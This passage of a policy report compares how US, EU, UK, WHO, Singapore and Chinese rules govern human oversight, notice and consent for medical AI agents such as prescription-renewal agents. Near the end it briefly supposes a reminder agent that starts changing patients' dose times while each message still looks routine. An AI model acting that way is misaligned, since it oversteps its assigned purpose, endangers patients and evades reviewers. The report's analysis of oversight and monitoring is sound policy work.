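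The exception makes sense only for clinics that can show their reviewers find most errors. California could require such evidence, for example from tests in which a clinic plants errors in drafts and removes them before sending. A simpler change would be to keep a one-line notice in every case, such as "drafted by AI and checked by Dr Lee". This would take almost no effort and would put a doctor's name to a specific claim that the doctor should be able to defend.

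None of this helps with an agent that sends messages by itself. The notice has to appear in the message, so if a doctor reads a sample of messages the following week, it is too late for the exception to apply.

### What hospitals are told to do

The Joint Commission accredits more than 20,000 US healthcare organisations, and many hospitals rely on its accreditation to take part in Medicare. In September 2025, it published AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up formal governance, test tools locally, monitor them after installation, train staff and report safety events confidentially. They should also notify patients when AI directly affects their care and obtain consent where appropriate.

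The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. By emphasising local monitoring, the guidance also fills part of the gap in the FDA's approach, because only the hospital can see whether its doctors have time to read what the agent prepares. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves each hospital to decide the hardest question about consent.

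### Federal efforts to override state law

The Trump administration and many technology companies want one national standard in place of differing state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money and called for legislation to override state laws.

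An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override as of December 2026, so clinics should assume that AB 3030 and the Texas and Illinois laws still bind them. A future override would need careful drafting. Laws about AI notices are easy to identify, but a rule that only licensed people may prescribe is harder to identify because it was written long before AI, and it restricts agents more than any notice law does.

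Federal device law already overrides some state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices go through a less demanding review, which gives their makers much less protection from lawsuits, and makers of agents that the FDA has never reviewed have none.

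### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | Oversight required | Notice or consent required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal exemption for decision support | Software developers | A professional must be able to review the basis independently | None for patients | December 2016; current guidance January 2026 |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Private Medicare plans | Professional review before a denial for medical necessity | Reasons for denial and appeal rights; no AI notice | Coverage from January 2024 |
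| WISeR | Companies in the pilot | Licensed clinician decides that a request fails | No specific AI consent | January 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers | Licensed professional decides medical necessity | AI use described in written policies | January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | Medical director reviews each denial for medical necessity | No AI notice | July 2026 |
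| California AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | None, but review removes the duty to give notice | AI notice and a way to reach a person | January 2025 |
| California AB 489 | AI developers and deployers | None | No false suggestion of a licensed human | January 2026 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners | Review of all AI-created records | Notice | September 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Healthcare providers, among others | None specific to clinical review | Notice by first treatment, with an emergency exception | January 2026 |
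| Illinois therapy law | Therapy providers and companies | Licensed professional conducts therapy and approves AI treatment plans | Written consent for AI support in recorded or transcribed sessions | August 2025 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody; voluntary for healthcare organisations | Local testing, governance and monitoring | Notice when AI directly affects care; consent where appropriate | Published September 2025 |

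## What regulators expect in Europe, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

Three European Union laws are relevant to medical AI agents. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, the Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not yet apply to medical devices, so the GDPR matters more for now.

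Older EU medicines law would also be an obstacle to a service like Utah's, because it defines a prescription as one that a qualified professional issues. A renewal agent at level A3 is therefore mostly hypothetical in Europe, but it is a good test case for what the newer laws would require.

### Which medical systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The second category covers medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess devices. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official FAQ on how the two laws interact, concludes that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk. A renewal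 agent decides whether treatment continues, so it would almost certainly be high-risk. The manufacturer can use one set of documents and one assessment for both laws, as long as it meets the requirements of each.

The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, pricing health insurance and ranking emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives non-binding examples. The table shows how the draft would classify five systems that are not themselves medical devices.

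| Use of AI | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Judging the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | High-risk |
| Prioritising people for publicly funded home care | High-risk |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who must also review them before deciding on benefits | Exempt |
| Booking medical appointments | Not high-risk |

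The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what a system is for, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding one. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system does a narrow or preparatory task, as with the summaries. This approach handles patient ranking better than Liu and Liu's scale, which can rate an influential ranking as mere advice. The draft also treats agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting triage among five agents.

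The classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the classification just by excluding medical use in its terms of service if its own examples promote that use. A hospital can also take on the provider's duties by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that connected a general office assistant to its prescribing software could become responsible for the assistant's design as well as its use.

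### The five abilities that Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable the people responsible for oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. Dr Baker, who supervises the renewal agent in the earlier example, would need to know that it cannot access blood tests from another hospital, and would need a way to notice if pharmacists suddenly started rejecting more of its renewals.

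The EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a low standard, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in Qazi's trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism is persuasive, because a provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot stop a hospital from giving one reviewer 900 actions per shift.

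Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A decision support tool might output a risk score, but an agent's output may be a prescription renewal that has already gone to the pharmacy, so the overseer needs a record of the steps that led to it. A log entry such as "no potassium result found, renewed anyway" would be more useful than a general explanation of the model.

In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, Dr Baker can still cancel a lisinopril renewal before the patient collects the tablets. An irreversible act, such as telling a patient to stop a blood thinner, can be overridden only before it takes effect, which is a good reason to keep such acts at level A2.

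Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A renewal agent halts safely only if a clinician takes over its unfinished requests.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for AI agents to take delegated actions within limits. It does not require a person to approve each medical act. The legislators did require prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

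### What hospitals must do and what patients must be told

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are close to those for meaningful oversight, but they do not include time. A hospital that gives reviewers five seconds per case is arguably not supporting them, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

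Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a renewal agent, because a patient's potassium can rise slowly over several 90-day renewals, and the hospital may have deleted the record of the first renewal by the time anyone investigates.

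Patients' rights under the Act depend heavily on why a system is classed as high-risk. Deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people the right to request an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

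Neither right covers a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If an agent renews a patient's lisinopril, the patient might have no right to be told, though someone whom software ranks as a low priority for home care would. This difference is hard to justify by risk, since the renewal could cause cardiac arrest.

Another duty partly fills the gap. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that telephones a patient must therefore identify itself as AI. The duty does not cover an agent that renews a prescription without contacting the patient, because that agent does not interact with anyone. California's law on AI messages does not cover this case either.

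### Later dates and a reform that could remove the duties

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley, it did so because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
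| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The 2030 date was already in the original Act. Other systems on the market before their deadline have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley adds that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company could keep selling an old design. Most AI agents change too often to stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives a company a reason to delay a safety improvement that would count as a significant change.

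Medical devices may never become directly subject to Article 14. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the device regulations, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of duties. The debate is now about a reform of the device regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make those regulations the primary framework.

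The effect depends on which part of the AI Act's product list covers medical devices. They are now in Section A, so the full high-risk requirements will apply. According to the European Commission, only a few articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them. If legislators moved medical devices there, the device rules would need their own provisions on oversight. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

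A single set of rules would save manufacturers some duplicate work. But device regulators mostly examine products, so moving to device rules could easily drop deployers' duties to assign competent overseers, suspend use and keep logs.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

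Health data has stricter rules. A decision based on it is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. A contract with the patient is therefore not enough. If a company relies on consent, the patient must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

A renewal agent at level A3 probably falls under Article 22. It uses health data and decides without a person. The significance of the effect is more debatable, but guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 gives decisions affecting access to health services as an example. Refusing a heart patient's tablets clearly has a significant effect. Renewing them probably does too, because the patient will take a drug for 90 days because of the decision. Renewing a vitamin might not. If the agent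 escalates a case to a doctor who decides it properly, the final decision is not solely automated.

Without a specific law, a clinic would therefore need the patient's explicit consent to an automated decision based on their data, separate from their consent to take lisinopril. This consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is to go without the drug. In practice, the clinic would have to offer a clinician's decision within a reasonable time. European data law comes close to giving patients a right to a human decision, which they mostly lack in the United States.

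The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. For the patient on lisinopril, this partly makes up for the lack of an explanation under Article 86. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's.

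### Whether a hasty signature is enough

Under the 2018 guidance, a clinic cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a doctor sign every renewal. The doctor's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The doctor must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation that routinely applies a machine's output without anyone really influencing the result is still making automated decisions.

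Two court rulings from 2023 support this reading. An Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts by automated decision, because Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, the company that makes a renewal agent could be responsible for an automated decision even though a doctor at the clinic signs the prescription.

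Suppose a clinic's logs record that a doctor approved forty renewals in two minutes, or three seconds each. The clinic would struggle to show that the doctor had considered the data, so Article 22 would probably apply. The renewals would then be unlawful without explicit consent. If the doctor instead spent two minutes on each renewal and opened the blood tests, Article 22 would not apply, even if all forty approvals matched the agent's recommendation. The law is uncertain for cases in between, because the GDPR sets no minimum review time or override rate. Checking 10 percent of renewals afterwards would not change how Article 22 applies to the other 90 percent.

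This rule is better than California's exception for reviewed messages because its application depends on whether the review could have changed the result. But it is hard to enforce because only the clinic has the logs.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate many significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction largely remains for decisions that use health data. A clinic still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

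The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which writes the idea behind the 2018 guidance into law. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. They could, for example, specify that bulk approvals do not count, which would settle the case of the forty hasty signatures.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Great Britain's rules derive from an older EU directive, which lets manufacturers self-certify much software that would need review by a notified body in the EU. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework in 2026. Its call for evidence included two questions that agents make more urgent: how to keep patients safe as AI systems change after approval,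 and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals.

NHS England relies on clinical safety standards that bind both software suppliers and the organisations that install their products. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician responsible for the system's hazard log and safety case. The role is close to that of a named medical director, which Utah's agreement lacks. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England also expects clinicians to check the notes before relying on them. It treats products that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices, even though they only produce text.

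The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Under its prescribing guidance, they are responsible for every prescription they sign, including repeats of a medicine a colleague started, and must make sure each one is safe and appropriate. A doctor who let renewals go out under their name without seeing them, as in Utah, would plainly breach this guidance. The GMC also expects doctors seeking consent to discuss what matters to the individual patient, in line with the *Montgomery* ruling.

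British practice also has a precedent for delegating within limits. Under electronic repeat dispensing, a prescriber can authorise up to a year of medicine in advance, and the pharmacist asks about changes in the patient's health before each supply. An agent could help ask those questions without prescribing anything. That would save less of the doctor's time than Utah's system, but a clinician would have approved the treatment, and a pharmacist could still refuse to supply it.

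### The World Health Organization, Singapore and China

The World Health Organization's (WHO) non-binding 2021 guidance on AI for health makes human autonomy its first principle, so people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. Under what the WHO calls "human warranty", patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and use, and its operators set up points of human supervision where problems are likely. The guidance does not require a person to approve every output. In its 2024 guidance on large generative models, which is also non-binding, the WHO suggests that governments consider compensation funds that pay injured patients without proof of fault.

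Singapore's communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary and covers all industries, but it fits a renewal agent better than most medical guidance does. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and permissions before launch, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. They should also require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and check whether that approval still works, because reviewers can come to rely on the agent too much (automation bias). The framework does not set a minimum standard for reviewers' performance, so a hospital would have to choose its own.

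China's National Health Commission has taken the strictest position. Its 2022 rules for online care prohibit AI software from impersonating or replacing a doctor. The treating doctor must write each prescription personally, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. These rules clearly exclude an agent at level A3 and, read literally, may also exclude drafts at level A2.

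A ban on drafts prevents doctors from anchoring on them, but it also gives up the time an agent could save on simple renewals. An online clinic could still have a doctor copy out whatever the AI recommends. The rules cover online care, so they do not determine what a hospital may do for patients it sees in person.

### Whether these rules suit an agent that keeps acting

Most of these rules were developed for systems that produce a result for a person to read. The AI Act's duty on automation bias, for example, singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Singapore's regulator concluded that agents needed their own framework. The European Commission's draft instead applies the existing categories to agents and treats their linked actions as a whole.

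The European approach has some merit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for as long as a system is in use, in proportion to its autonomy, and a way to stop it. A renewal agent with firm limits, good monitoring and a clinician ready to take over could meet these requirements without anyone approving each renewal.

Regulators assess a product against its stated purpose, which works less well when an agent chooses its own steps. A reminder agent may start changing dose times, as in the levodopa example. Each message still looks like a reminder, and none would alarm a reviewer who did not know the patient's usual schedule. The overseer has to follow the whole sequence, including any steps that another company's agent took.

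Some critics doubt that human oversight of AI systems, including agents, can do what laws expect of it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people generally cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, and that such policies legitimise flawed systems and shift blame away from the institutions that adopt them. He would require institutions to justify a system and show that the proposed oversight works before using the system. Others see more use in existing law. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reported that Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested organisations take cues from the GDPR when designing oversight.

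Green's demand for evidence is the most useful addition to Article 14, and it would not need a separate law for agents. The standards still in preparation could require providers to measure what share of planted errors an overseer notices, how long the overseer takes to stop the agent, and how many actions the agent completes in the meantime. If the overseer of the hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions a day needs half an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent, staff would have about 200 actions to check and, where possible, reverse.
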